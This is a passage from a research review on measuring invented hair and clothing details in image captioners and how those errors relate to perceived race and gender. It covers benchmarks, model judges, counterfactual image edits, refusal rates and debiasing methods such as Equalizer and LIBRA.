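A model can correctly answer "No" to "Is the man wearing a tie?" and still put a tie in its caption. In an example from Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant that wasn't in the room, then answered "No" when asked whether there was one. The reverse also happens. In an example from Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, the same model described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, but said there was one when asked. Kaul and colleagues compared many models and found that those with fewer yes/no errors often invented more in free descriptions.

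A model's answers can still help to check its captions. Han and colleagues checked by hand LLaVA-1.5's answers to 100 questions about details in its own descriptions. Its "no" answers were right 94 percent of the time for objects and 80 percent for attributes. A "no" is therefore a good reason to look at a caption again.

Even when a model's "yes" answers are usually right, they can let many invented objects through. In the same check, "yes" was right 97 percent of the time for objects, but Wang and Lai found that models denied only 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had invented and confirmed the rest. Both can be true because most objects in captions are real. In one of Wang and Lai's tests, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 3,334 real objects and 498 invented ones. If it confirmed all the real ones and half of the invented ones, 93 percent of its "yes" answers would be right, yet 249 inventions would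 pass the check.

### Do attribute benchmarks cover hair and clothes?

Several benchmarks test more than whether an object is present. For *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 1,004 pictures and asked models about the number, actions and state (including colour and shape) of the things in them. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model accepts something absent or denies something present. GPT-4V scored 94.5 out of 100 for the existence of objects and 82.2 for attributes. AMBER also has models describe the pictures freely, but it scores those descriptions only on objects, so it would miss an invented hairstyle.

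Later work covers parts of a person's appearance:

| Work | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Yes/no questions about facial attributes, such as the shape of ears | Free descriptions, and separate results for each attribute |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes/no questions about colour, material and state | Free descriptions in the main test, and hairstyles |
| *Misbinding* | The colour of objects and of clothes on the upper body | The type of garment, and hairstyles |
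| *Product Labeling* | 18 attributes of clothes in product photographs | Whether the garment is there at all |

*Misbinding* in the table is short for *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models assign one object's colour to another. This test could catch a blue shirt described as red, but not a shirt described as a suit.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful figures for clothes. The three small models they tested wrongly answered "yes" for 32 to 47 percent of absent colours and 16 to 26 percent of absent materials. The reported rate for leather was 26 percent, and none of those errors came from faulty labels. This makes it more plausible that some of the leather jackets in the PAIRS word lists were made of another material, although the two studies tested different models.

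*Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports overall F1 scores of 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61 percent for GPT-5, but only 34 and 37 percent for "NA", the answer when there is nothing to report. Both models were much worse at recognising such cases than at naming a fabric or neckline. The prompt also told the models what they were looking at, for example "A women's dress photographed from front view", so the test can't show whether they would have invented the dress.

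None of these benchmarks measures how often a free description invents an afro, a suit or a tie, but Kaul and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so. They give a language model each description without the picture and ask whether it implies that a given object is there. They count a case only when several models and wordings of the question agree. This method made about half as many errors as CHAIR's word matching. If hairstyles and garments replaced the list of objects, a language model could read the captions automatically, and people would need to label each picture only once.

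### Models as judges

A second vision-language model could replace the human annotators too. How well such judges agree with people depends heavily on what they receive.

Model judges do best when they are given the right answer. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), language models compared captions with checklists drawn from human descriptions. Their agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answer agreed with a person on 342 of 348 items. Neither result shows that a model can tell from a photograph alone whether someone is wearing a tie.

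In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which is closer to that task, GPT-4o answered questions about pictures, and expert annotators judged 95 percent of a sample of its answers correct. But even a 5 percent error rate would be a problem if inventions were rare. Suppose captions mention 1,000 ties, of which 950 are real and 50 invented, and a model checking them is wrong about 5 percent of each group. It will reject about 48 real ties and 48 invented ones, so about half of the ties it rejects will be real.

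Using several judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and three models compare generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. The models agreed with each other more than the people did (a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.30), but two models had a kappa of just 0.12 to 0.14 with the human majority, and the third reached 0.30. Judging how strongly an image expresses a value is much vaguer than checking whether someone is wearing a tie, so these figures don't apply directly to captions, but they show that model judges can share a standard that people don't. Wang and Lai had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 decide whether objects were in pictures, and the runs agreed on 96 percent of the cases that both decided. Because both runs used the same model, their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

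A language prior shared by the captioner and the judge would be especially damaging here. In a made-up example, a captioner invents ties for 5 percent of the men without one and 1 percent of the women without one. The judge has the same bias toward ties on men, so it accepts 60 percent of the invented ties on men but only 10 percent of those on women. The measured rates of invented ties would be 2 percent for men and 0.9 percent for women. A fivefold difference would shrink to about twofold because the judge missed the stereotypical inventions most often.

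Showing the judge the caption may also lead it to accept details that the picture contradicts. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that answered a direct question about a picture correctly, then accepted a plausible response that contradicted the picture. Researchers should therefore ask the judge, as they would a person, what is at the man's collar before showing it the caption. They should also compare its labels with human ones for each attribute and perceived group, since good overall agreement could hide poor performance on locs.

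### How a faithful answer can be biased

In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) used GPT-4o to score the responses of 15 vision-language models for both faithfulness and bias. They tested the models on 1,343 pairs of news pictures and questions, and people verified the reference answers and the labels for age, gender, race and occupation. The researchers concluded that higher faithfulness did not necessarily mean lower bias.

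Their definitions explain how this can happen:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims × 100

bias = biased opinions / all opinions × 100

Suppose a response makes ten claims about an office, nine of them correct. The tenth is an opinion, that the woman at the desk is probably a secretary, which nothing in the picture supports. The response scores 90 for faithfulness but 100 for bias, because its only opinion is biased. Another response offers no opinions and makes three factual claims, one of them about a tie that isn't in the picture. It scores 67 for faithfulness and 0 for bias.

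The bias score could therefore miss invented hairstyles and clothing, since "he is wearing a tie" is a factual claim. It also rates one response at a time, so it doesn't compare error rates between groups.

Phi-4 had the highest faithfulness score, 81.7, and a bias score of 17.1. Qwen2.5-VL scored 69.0 for faithfulness and 9.5 for bias. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.5, so the more faithful models tended to be somewhat more biased. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some models lower their bias score by saying less about people, which also makes their answers less informative. The correlation is tentative because it covers only 15 models and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also don't report how often the GPT-4o judge agreed with people.

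### Did the word come from the right place?

Another kind of check looks for the part of the picture that led to a word. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) wanted captioners to be "right for the right reasons", for instance by writing "man" because of the person rather than a nearby laptop. They tested this in two ways. The first, Grad-CAM, uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each area contributed to the word. The second divides the picture into a grid of 100 cells, blanks out one cell at a time and measures how far the probability of "man" or "woman" falls. The captioner passes if the most important point lies inside the person's outline.

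With the blanking method, an ordinary captioner passed for 43 percent of the pictures, compared with 21 percent for a point chosen at random. The Equalizer, which the researchers trained to rely on the person, did better. For men, it passed 51 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the ordinary captioner.

The test is harder to apply to clothes. The blanked squares were 32 pixels wide in a picture resized to 299 by 299, so one square could cover a collar, a chin and part of the background. An invented tie also has no correct region for the map to highlight. If the photograph shows a bare throat, covering it removes evidence against the tie and could make the word more likely. The map might then highlight a desk or a jacket, which would help explain the error, but someone would still have to look at the throat to know that the caption was wrong. *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark for faulty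 captions, tests whether models can explain what is wrong with a caption and mark the part of the picture that proves it, which for an invented tie would be the bare throat.

Attention can also be misleading. Jayakumar and Thilak measured attention in LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 POPE questions and found that the model gave more weight to the picture when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, by about half a standard deviation.

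A blank picture, which Jiang and colleagues used to probe the language prior, can also help explain a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used 10,791 questions about absent attributes and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", first with the real picture and then with a plain grey one. False "yes" answers correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the real-picture score, but only at 0.07 to 0.18 with the grey-picture score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the language prior was not the main cause of these errors.

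This comparison favours the real-picture score, though, because the model answers "yes" whenever that score is above zero. The score was therefore bound to predict the answers, whatever had caused them. It also includes any influence of the language prior, so subtracting the grey-picture score would give a better estimate of what the photograph itself contributed.

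## How can one show that perceived race or gender caused the error?

A caption that describes a man with a shaved head as having an afro is wrong whatever his race. To show that his perceived race caused the error, researchers need to know how often the captioner makes the same mistake for other groups. They also need to rule out other differences between the groups' pictures as the cause.

### Comparing false-mention rates

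The false-mention rate for a perceived group g is

f(g) = pictures of group g without the attribute whose captions name it / all pictures of group g without the attribute

Suppose a captioner describes 1,000 men and 1,000 women, none of them wearing a tie, and mentions a tie for 30 of the men and 6 of the women. The rates are 3.0 and 0.6 percent, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Another 2,000 pictures would give slightly different counts, so the gap needs a margin of error. The usual 95 percent interval is

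(f₁ − f₂) ± 1.96 × √[f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures. The margin here is 1.2 points, so the interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.6 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

With 100 pictures per group and the same rates, the margin would be 3.7 points and the interval would run from −1.3 to 6.1. That interval includes zero, so the captioner might treat men and women alike. The captioner would invent about three ties for the men and one or none for the women, which is too few errors for the formula to be reliable.

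The formula also treats every picture as a separate piece of evidence, which ten edited versions of one photograph are not. If the pictures come in matched pairs, the researchers should compare within pairs. Say the captioner invents a tie for only the man in 26 of 1,000 pairs, for only the woman in 2 and for both in 4. The totals are still 30 and 6, but the pairs in which both captions are right or both are wrong no longer add noise:

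(26 − 2)/1,000 ± 1.96 × √[26 + 2 − (26 − 2)²/1,000]/1,000

This gives an interval of about 1.4 to 3.4 points, slightly narrower than before.

Testing many attributes raises the risk of a false alarm. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (*Ask Me Again Differently*, 2025) asked five vision-language models whether people in 5,010 photographs had each of 100 personality traits, wording each question in five ways. They counted a model as biased on a trait if any of the five wordings produced a statistically significant difference between groups. By that rule, an unbiased model would be counted as biased on 5 percent of traits if the wordings always gave the same result, and on 23 percent if they behaved independently. The five models were counted as biased on 98 to 100 percent of traits on average, far more than chance would produce. But with thousands of photographs, even tiny differences become statistically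 significant, so the size of the difference matters too.

The wording of the questions also changed the models' answers significantly. A test of captions should therefore use several prompts, such as "describe this picture" and "what does this person look like?"

### Changing one thing at a time

A clear gap in errors between pictures of men and women could have other causes, such as more of the men being in offices. Researchers can test for these causes by changing the pictures.

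| Change | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Change the person's perceived race or gender, keeping hair and clothes | The effect of the perceived group |
| Change the hair or clothes, keeping the person | Whether the caption follows what is visible |
| Hide the head or torso | What the captioner assumes from the rest of the picture |
| Give no picture | The language prior |

If a captioner still mentions ties more often for men when the torso is hidden, it must be using the face, the hair or the surroundings. The earlier masking experiment with OSCAR worked similarly but scored whole captions. A test without a picture provides only a baseline, because there is no perceived group to compare unless the prompt names one.

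Changing a woman into a man in the image may add a suit to the caption only because the caption now begins with "a man in a". That is still an effect of perceived gender, so researchers who compared only captions with the same gender word would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

### A two-by-two test

Changing the person and the hair separately produces four versions of each picture. The table gives hypothetical results for three captioners, as the percentage of captions that mention an afro.

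| Captioner | Hair in the picture | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Afro | 70% | 70% |
| A | Shaved head | 1% | 1% |
| B | Afro | 40% | 5% |
| B | Shaved head | 40% | 5% |
| C | Afro | 80% | 55% |
| C | Shaved head | 15% | 1% |

Captioner A follows the picture. It misses some afros, but the man's race makes no difference. Captioner B follows the stereotype, mentioning afros eight times as often for Black men, regardless of the hair shown. Captioner C follows both. It responds strongly to the hair, but when the men have shaved heads, it still invents an afro for 15 percent of the Black men and 1 percent of the white men.

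C's 14-point gap for shaved heads comes from inventing details that fit a stereotype, while its 25-point gap for real afros comes from mentioning them for some groups more than others. Merging the rows would hide this distinction, as word counts do.

The example uses shaved heads because nobody could mistake one for an afro. Extra rows for pictures with twists or loose curls could measure mislabelling separately.

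In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a larger version of this design to test software that classifies faces by gender. Such software had made the most errors on darker-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament. But hair length also varied with skin colour in those photographs, and almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

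On the generated faces, the researchers' own two classifiers made more errors for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. Skin tone had no consistent effect when hair length and gender were the same, so hair length may explain some of the apparent effect of skin tone. The result may not hold for commercial systems, but it shows why a test of racial bias has to control for hair.

Their generator sometimes changed more than they wanted. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine until the researchers corrected for it, and people perceived at least one face as male that was meant to be female. The researchers therefore relied on human labels of what each face looked like. They also discarded 2,287 of the 8,000 faces for looking fake or having an ambiguous skin tone, hair length or gender. They paid 1.2 cents per label for about 520,000 labels, or roughly $6,200.

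### When an editor changes the clothes too

Image editors create a similar problem today. Suppose a researcher asks one to turn a woman in an open-necked shirt into a man, and it also adds a tie. If the researcher assumes the clothes stayed the same, they will count a caption that correctly mentions the tie as a stereotyped invention.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue that attributes nobody requested should count as hallucinations in generated pictures too. For example, the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat. Their paper proposes a definition and doesn't measure how often this happens, but other work has found large differences in clothing between genders. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared pictures whose prompts differed only in words for gender. On a scale from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine), bow ties, fedoras and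 suspenders scored 1, shawls 0.02 and veils 0. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) includes eight example pictures from a DALL-E model, each with a classifier's score for the presence of a suit. The four pictures of men scored 0.69 to 0.91, and the four of women scored 0.18 to 0.30.

Those pictures came from text alone, whereas an image editor starts with a picture that it could preserve. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and also gay or straight. They then trained classifiers to tell the results apart.

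| Pictures compared | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Hispanic" and "white" versions | 99.8% |
| Two halves of the "white" versions | 52% |
| "Gay" and "straight" versions | 83 to 88% |
| Two halves of the "gay" versions | 50 to 53% |

Datta and colleagues didn't count changes in hairstyle or clothing, and the 99.8 percent doesn't prove that either changed. Even a perfect editor would produce pictures that are easy to tell apart, because changing someone's apparent race should alter skin and facial features.

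The result for sexual orientation is better evidence of unrequested changes, because being gay or straight has no particular look, so any consistent visual difference must come from associations the models have learned. Hair accounted for about half of the evidence a classifier used to separate the two versions in pictures of people who looked female, and about a quarter in pictures of people who looked male. These shares don't measure how many hairstyles changed. In a pilot test, the models also added romantic partners and rainbow flags, which the researchers then had to forbid in the prompt.

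Changing the clothes in a portrait can also alter the person. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image editors 84 portraits and 20 requests, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the requests mentioned race or skin colour. According to two AI judges, the editors lightened the skin in 72 to 75 percent of the pictures made from Indian and Black portraits, compared with 44 percent for white portraits. Human raters saw less lightening overall but also found significant differences between racial groups.

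This could confound the two-by-two test. If editing an image to put a Black man in a suit also lightens his skin, a researcher can't tell which change affected the caption. Asking only for a suit might cause less drift than asking for a new occupation, but Seo and colleagues didn't test that.

### Why the rarest combinations are the hardest to make

The two-by-two test needs pictures that break the usual pattern, such as a white man with an afro, but these are the rarest pictures in an image-editing model's training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two methods of adding beards to women in photographs of celebrities. One succeeded 75 percent of the time, according to a classifier, but the beards looked pasted on. The other had learned which features normally occur together. It succeeded only 1 percent of the time and usually left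 the face almost unchanged.

Faulty image edits could mislead a test of captions. A captioner might react to a badly pasted beard or afro because it looks strange. If the editor ignores the request, the two pictures are nearly identical, so the captioner would treat them alike, which could look like fairness.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) points out that changing a person's apparent sex in a photograph may require altering a beard or hairline, so nobody can change it while leaving everything else the same. For the study, researchers edited photographs from two collections of faces to make 720 and 632 pairs, then had five people judge whether each edit was correct.

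Discarding bad edits is sensible, but it can skew the sample. If most of the discarded pictures show white men with afros, the remaining pictures of such men may all show loose curls, which are easier to draw. Researchers should report how many pictures they discarded from each of the four cells.

### Controlling the edits

Naming the features that must stay the same can help keep an image editor from changing them. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) changed the gender of people in photographs and had to specify blond hair in the prompt to preserve it. Seo and colleagues added descriptions of each person's skin tone, facial features and hair to their requests. With the editor that had altered race the most, this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits and by 0.06 for white portraits, which had changed little to begin with.

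Another approach is to edit only the face. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, made ten versions of each of 48 photographs, covering five races and two genders. They told the editor to keep the clothes, pose and background. They left out the original photographs so that every picture compared had gone through the same editor.

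Their checks suggest that the method mostly worked. Versions of the same photograph differed by an average of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, and GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9 percent of the pictures it checked. Putting a man's face on a woman's body could look odd, so the researchers compared versions that kept the original gender with versions that changed it. The gender gap in the models' salary estimates persisted when face and body matched, though it was somewhat smaller (0.112 against 0.148).

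These pictures would be better for testing captions about ties than captions about afros, because the hair can differ between versions. The instructions allowed the hairstyle and accessories to change if the new face required it. The average difference outside the face could also stay low even if the editor added a tie. If the differences run from 0 to 1, a tie covering 1 percent of that area could change completely and add no more than 0.01 to the average. People would need to label the hair and clothes in every edited picture again, without knowing what the editor was supposed to change.

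Chen and colleagues asked models to compare people's incomes, education and safety, and to suggest salaries, so their results don't cover captions. But anyone could run a captioner on the same pictures and count how often it mentions a tie that isn't there. With only 48 original photographs, this test would detect large differences at best.

*GeoBiaset* (2026), which tests how well models guess where a photograph was taken, varies clothing as well as race and gender. It includes 28 versions of each scene, crossing seven races with four combinations of gender and attire. But the editing prompt also specifies a pretty person who looks as if they belong in the scene, and the backgrounds may vary. Without new labels, the effects of those changes would be hard to separate from the effect of race.

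### Matching real photographs

Real photographs avoid editing mistakes, but their settings differ between groups. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for gender in four photo collections in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in each picture identified the person's gender 71 to 81 percent of the time. Another classifier, which received the pictures with the person blacked out, was right 58 to 66 percent of the time.

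The researchers then asked vision-language models questions such as whether the person could become a teacher, and compared the share of "yes" answers for men and women. Slightly blurring the background changed this gap by 166 percent for one model on COCO pictures. Such percentages can exaggerate small changes, since a gap that grows from 1 point to 2.7 points has changed by about that much. Still, a gap that depends so heavily on the background is weak evidence of how the model responds to the person. The researchers recommend reporting how much a bias score shifts when the background is altered this way, and the same check would work for neckties that captions invent.

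Zhao and colleagues tried to remove differences in setting by matching COCO photographs. They covered the people, used a vision model to turn the rest of each picture into a list of numbers, and paired each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned person. They kept the best 40 percent of the matches, 876 pictures in all.

They checked the matching by training a classifier to predict skin tone from the covered pictures. They measured its AUC, the percentage chance that it ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other. Random guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. The classifier scored 44.7, with a margin of 9.3, so they found no reliable difference between the settings. A small difference is still possible because the range extends up to 54.0.

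Zhao and colleagues then trained another classifier to guess skin tone from which of 100 common words each caption contained. They left out words for race.

| Captions | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 61.8 | 3.8 |
| Att2in | 62.8 | 1.5 |
| DiscCap | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| Oscar | 64.4 | 2.8 |
| FC | 65.9 | 4.2 |
| Transformer | 66.0 | 1.4 |
| AoANet | 68.0 | 1.8 |

All the scores are above 50, so the choice of words revealed something about skin tone even though the settings were similar. It is less certain that the captioners revealed more than people did. The captioners' margins include only how much the score varied when the researchers trained the same captioner five times, not the uncertainty from the choice of pictures. With only 176 test pictures and one caption per picture, a score of 65 would have a margin of about 8 points from the choice of pictures alone, enough to cover the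 whole difference between humans and AoANet.

The result was different in a second test, where the classifier received a numerical summary of each caption's meaning instead of its individual words. Human captions scored 68.9, while those from the captioners scored only 52.2 to 56.3. The captioners may therefore have used different words with similar meanings. In AoANet's captions, for example, "road" was more strongly associated with darker-skinned people than "street" was.

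For studying invented hair and clothes, the main weakness is that Zhao and colleagues covered the people before matching the images. That was a reasonable way to control for the setting, but it also hid hairstyles and clothing, so a man in a tie could be matched with a man in a T-shirt. Accurate captions of the two images would then help the classifier tell skin tones apart. The scores are evidence that wording differs by skin tone, but they can't show that a captioner invented anything.

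Researchers could solve this by matching only pictures in which the attribute is absent. For ties, they could label the clothes, keep the people without ties, and then match the settings. Finding enough photographs would be difficult. Even if all 876 pictures showed people without ties, there would be 438 per group, and a gap of 2.4 points between rates of 3.0 and 0.6 percent would have an interval of about 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing the pictures with ties would widen the interval further.

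### When a model refuses to answer

A model that refuses to describe some people can appear less biased than it is. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave recent models 300 prompts from each of four older bias tests. They counted any answer that couldn't be used to compare groups, including "unsure", as a refusal.

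| Test | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRS | 35% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 81% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| ModSCAN | 49% (GPT-5) | 98% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| VLA-gender | 71% (InternVL3.5) | 98% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| SBBench | 80% (Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5) | 100% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

These tests often ask models to guess a person's job or character. According to the researchers, simple requests to describe a picture avoid refusals, so refusals should be less of a problem for captions. But because invented details are rare, even a modest number of refusals could affect the results.

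The captioner in the earlier example invents ties for 30 of 1,000 men and 6 of 1,000 women. Suppose it now refuses to describe 200 of the men, including 24 of those 30. This could happen if its safety rules apply mainly to formal portraits, where it also invents most of its ties. The false-mention rate for the remaining 800 men is 6/800, or 0.75 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the women. The gap has almost disappeared, although the captioner's associations have not changed.

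Researchers can calculate how much the refusals might be hiding. If a group has n pictures without the attribute, x false mentions and r refusals, the rate without refusals would lie between

x/n and (x + r)/n

For the men, the range is 0.6 to 20.6 percent, which is too wide to be useful. With only ten refusals, it would be 0.6 to 1.6 percent. A test should therefore report refusals separately for each group and repeat the request to see whether the model eventually answers.

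Refusals can also leave gaps in a set of edited pictures. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, OpenAI's image model still refused 17 to 30 percent of requests after five attempts, depending on the collection of faces, while Google's refused almost none. OpenAI's model refused more often when the request mentioned Asian or Hispanic people than when it mentioned Black or white people. If researchers kept whatever pictures they received, the groups would no longer contain versions of the same faces.

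A captioner may also answer but never mention hair. Its false-mention rate for afros would then be zero, and only its failure to mention real afros would show that it leaves hair out. This is another reason to include both rows of the two-by-two test.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues avoided refusals by asking for something unrelated to the person in the photo. They attached a face with a note such as "I've attached my photo", then requested a story about an imaginary character. No model refused in their check. The characters' jobs and personalities varied with the user's apparent gender and race, and gender bias scores ranged from 14 to 48 out of 100. Chance could account for some of this, because their formula gives 100 to any occupation that appears in only one story.

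This method can show that a face triggers a stereotype, but it can't replace a test of captions, because a model that gives a character in a story dreadlocks hasn't made a mistake about the photograph.

### Two genders and two skin tones

Most of these comparisons divide people into men and women, and some into people with lighter and darker skin. Such labels can hide the cases where a captioner is most likely to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that annotators contradicted each other about gender most often when the person was a child, had an obscured face or had features that went against gender stereotypes, such as a woman with short hair. Dropping these pictures makes the groups clearer, but it also removes cases where a captioner may mistake the woman for a man and then describe a suit she isn't wearing.

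Skin tone is an imperfect substitute for race, especially in a test about hair. The lighter half of the six-point scale can include white, East Asian and Latino people, who differ in their hair and in the stereotypes about them. Malik and colleagues used a ten-step skin-tone scale, which captures more variation, but they still used only two genders.

Testing race and gender separately can also miss a problem that affects one combination, such as Black women. This is hard to fix with existing photographs because the numbers are small. For the 226 COCO pictures of darker-skinned women mentioned earlier, a false-mention rate of 3 percent would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, even if none of the pictures showed the attribute.

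Researchers can keep some of the ambiguity in perceived gender. If three annotators judge each person, researchers could report the false-mention rate for ties separately for people whom none, one, two or all three perceived as a man. A rate that rises with each step would suggest that a captioner invents ties more often the more masculine a person looks. This analysis would include people whom a two-way label would have left out.

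## Which corrections reduce invented attributes, and at what cost?

Early work on gender bias in captioners focused on words such as "man" and "woman", because errors in them are easy to count. Invented clothing received less attention, and one of the best-known corrections may have made it more common.

### The Equalizer and its side effect

Burns and colleagues built the Equalizer in 2018 so that a captioner would choose "man" or "woman" from the person's appearance, whatever else was in the picture. They added two penalties to the training of an ordinary captioner. One applies to pictures in which they had painted over the person with the picture's average colour. Since nothing about the person is visible, "man" and "woman" should be equally likely, and the penalty is the difference between them:

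|p(woman) − p(man)|

The other penalty applies to complete pictures. When the human caption says "woman", it is

p(man) / p(woman)

and when the caption says "man", the fraction is the other way up. A captioner that gives "man" a probability of 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.4. The penalty would be the same for 0.04, 0.10 and 0.86, so the captioner can still write "person" when it is unsure.

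On COCO pictures, the Equalizer reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.8 to 7.0 percent. Most of the improvement was for women. The original captioner called them men in 34 percent of their pictures, and the Equalizer did so in 13 percent. But part of the change came from leaving gender out more often. The share of men whose captions gave no gender rose from 21 to 36 percent, and the share correctly called men fell from 75 to 59 percent.

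For pictures containing a tie, Burns and colleagues report only that errors in the gender word fell from 1.7 to 1.1 percent. They did not count invented clothes.

When Hirota and colleagues retested the Equalizer in 2022, gender errors again fell, from 12.9 to 7.7 percent. But its LIC score rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine captioners they tested. LIC measures how much more a captioner's wording reveals about gender than human wording does. The researchers observed that the Equalizer tended to add words strongly associated with the gender it had named, "even if they are not in the image".

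LIC can rise even when a captioner invents nothing new. If a captioner always follows "man" with "in a suit" and "woman" with "in a dress", and it gets better at choosing the gender word, its clothing words will also match the person's gender more often, and a classifier will sort its captions by gender more accurately. This may explain some of the Equalizer's higher score, but probably not all of it, because five of the other captioners made fewer gender errors than the Equalizer and still had lower LIC scores.

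The training method may be another explanation. On pictures with the person painted over, the new penalty covered only "man" and "woman". For all other words, training still rewarded the captioner for reproducing the human caption. If that caption was "a man in a suit", the captioner received the words "a man in a" and a picture with a blank patch where the suit had been. It could only guess the clothes from the word "man" and the surroundings. Researchers could test this conjecture by leaving clothing words out of the training on painted-over pictures.

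The Equalizer's penalties address only the error of predicting a person's gender from the context, as when a captioner writes "man" because of a snowboard. They don't address the reverse error of predicting the context from the gender, as when it writes "suit" because it has written "man".

### Rewriting captions with LIBRA

*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) presents LIBRA, a method meant to reduce both errors. LIBRA trains a separate model to rewrite the captions, without changing the captioner.

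To train this model, they added stereotyped mistakes to COCO's human captions in two ways. To imitate guessing gender from context, they trained a classifier to guess the gender from the rest of each caption. Where it guessed wrong, they swapped the gender word, so a caption about a woman in a tie might become one about a man in a tie. To imitate guessing context from gender, they hid 15 percent of a caption's words and had a language model fill the gaps without the picture. They kept the results that made the person's gender clearly easier to guess, such as a caption that now placed a woman in a kitchen.

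The rewriting model then received each picture with a faulty caption and learned to restore the original. The researchers also hid a fifth of the faulty caption's words so that the model could not just copy them. Once trained, the model can rewrite captions from any captioner. In one example, it changes "a man wearing a suit holding a banana" to "a man in a jacket holding a banana". If he was wearing a jacket, "suit" was wrong, and LIBRA corrected it with a less specific word.

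The researchers applied LIBRA to nine captioners. The captioners' LIC scores before and after the correction can be compared with each other, but not with those from the 2022 study, where OSCAR scored 9.2 in the main test.

| Captioner | LIC before | LIC after | Gender errors before | Gender errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 | −0.3 | 23.6% | 5.7% |
| SAT | −0.3 | −1.4 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
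| FC | 2.9 | −0.2 | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Att2in | 1.1 | −0.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| UpDn | 4.7 | 1.5 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Transformer | 5.4 | 2.3 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| OSCAR | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| ClipCap | 1.1 | −1.5 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| GRIT | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.5% | 4.1% |

LIC fell for every captioner, but gender errors rose for OSCAR and GRIT, which had made the fewest before the correction. Afterward, all nine captioners had gender error rates between 3.9 and 5.7 percent. The rewriting model seems to have brought every captioner close to its own accuracy, improving the weak ones but making the best less accurate. A current captioner would probably need a much stronger rewriting model to benefit.

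Some of LIBRA's benefit came from checking the caption a second time. As a control, the researchers trained the rewriting model on captions with random mistakes. This lowered UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, close to LIBRA's 1.5. For OSCAR, random mistakes lowered it only to 2.0, compared with 0.3 for LIBRA, so training on stereotyped mistakes mattered more there.

Hirota and colleagues also compared LIBRA with the Equalizer on the same captioner. The Equalizer raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.4 and made fewer gender errors. In one example, the original caption described a man and a baby elephant in the water. The Equalizer produced "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog", and LIBRA produced a caption about a woman and a baby elephant. In another, the Equalizer replaced a description of a man and a woman standing together with "a man in a suit is holding a laptop".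 The researchers present these as examples of stereotyped wording and do not count how often captions mention suits or bikinis that are not in the picture.

A lower LIC does not measure how many invented attributes LIBRA removed, either. In a caption about a man in front of a truck, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing". Both words fit the picture, but human captions use "posing" more often for women, so the change makes the man's gender harder to guess without correcting an error.

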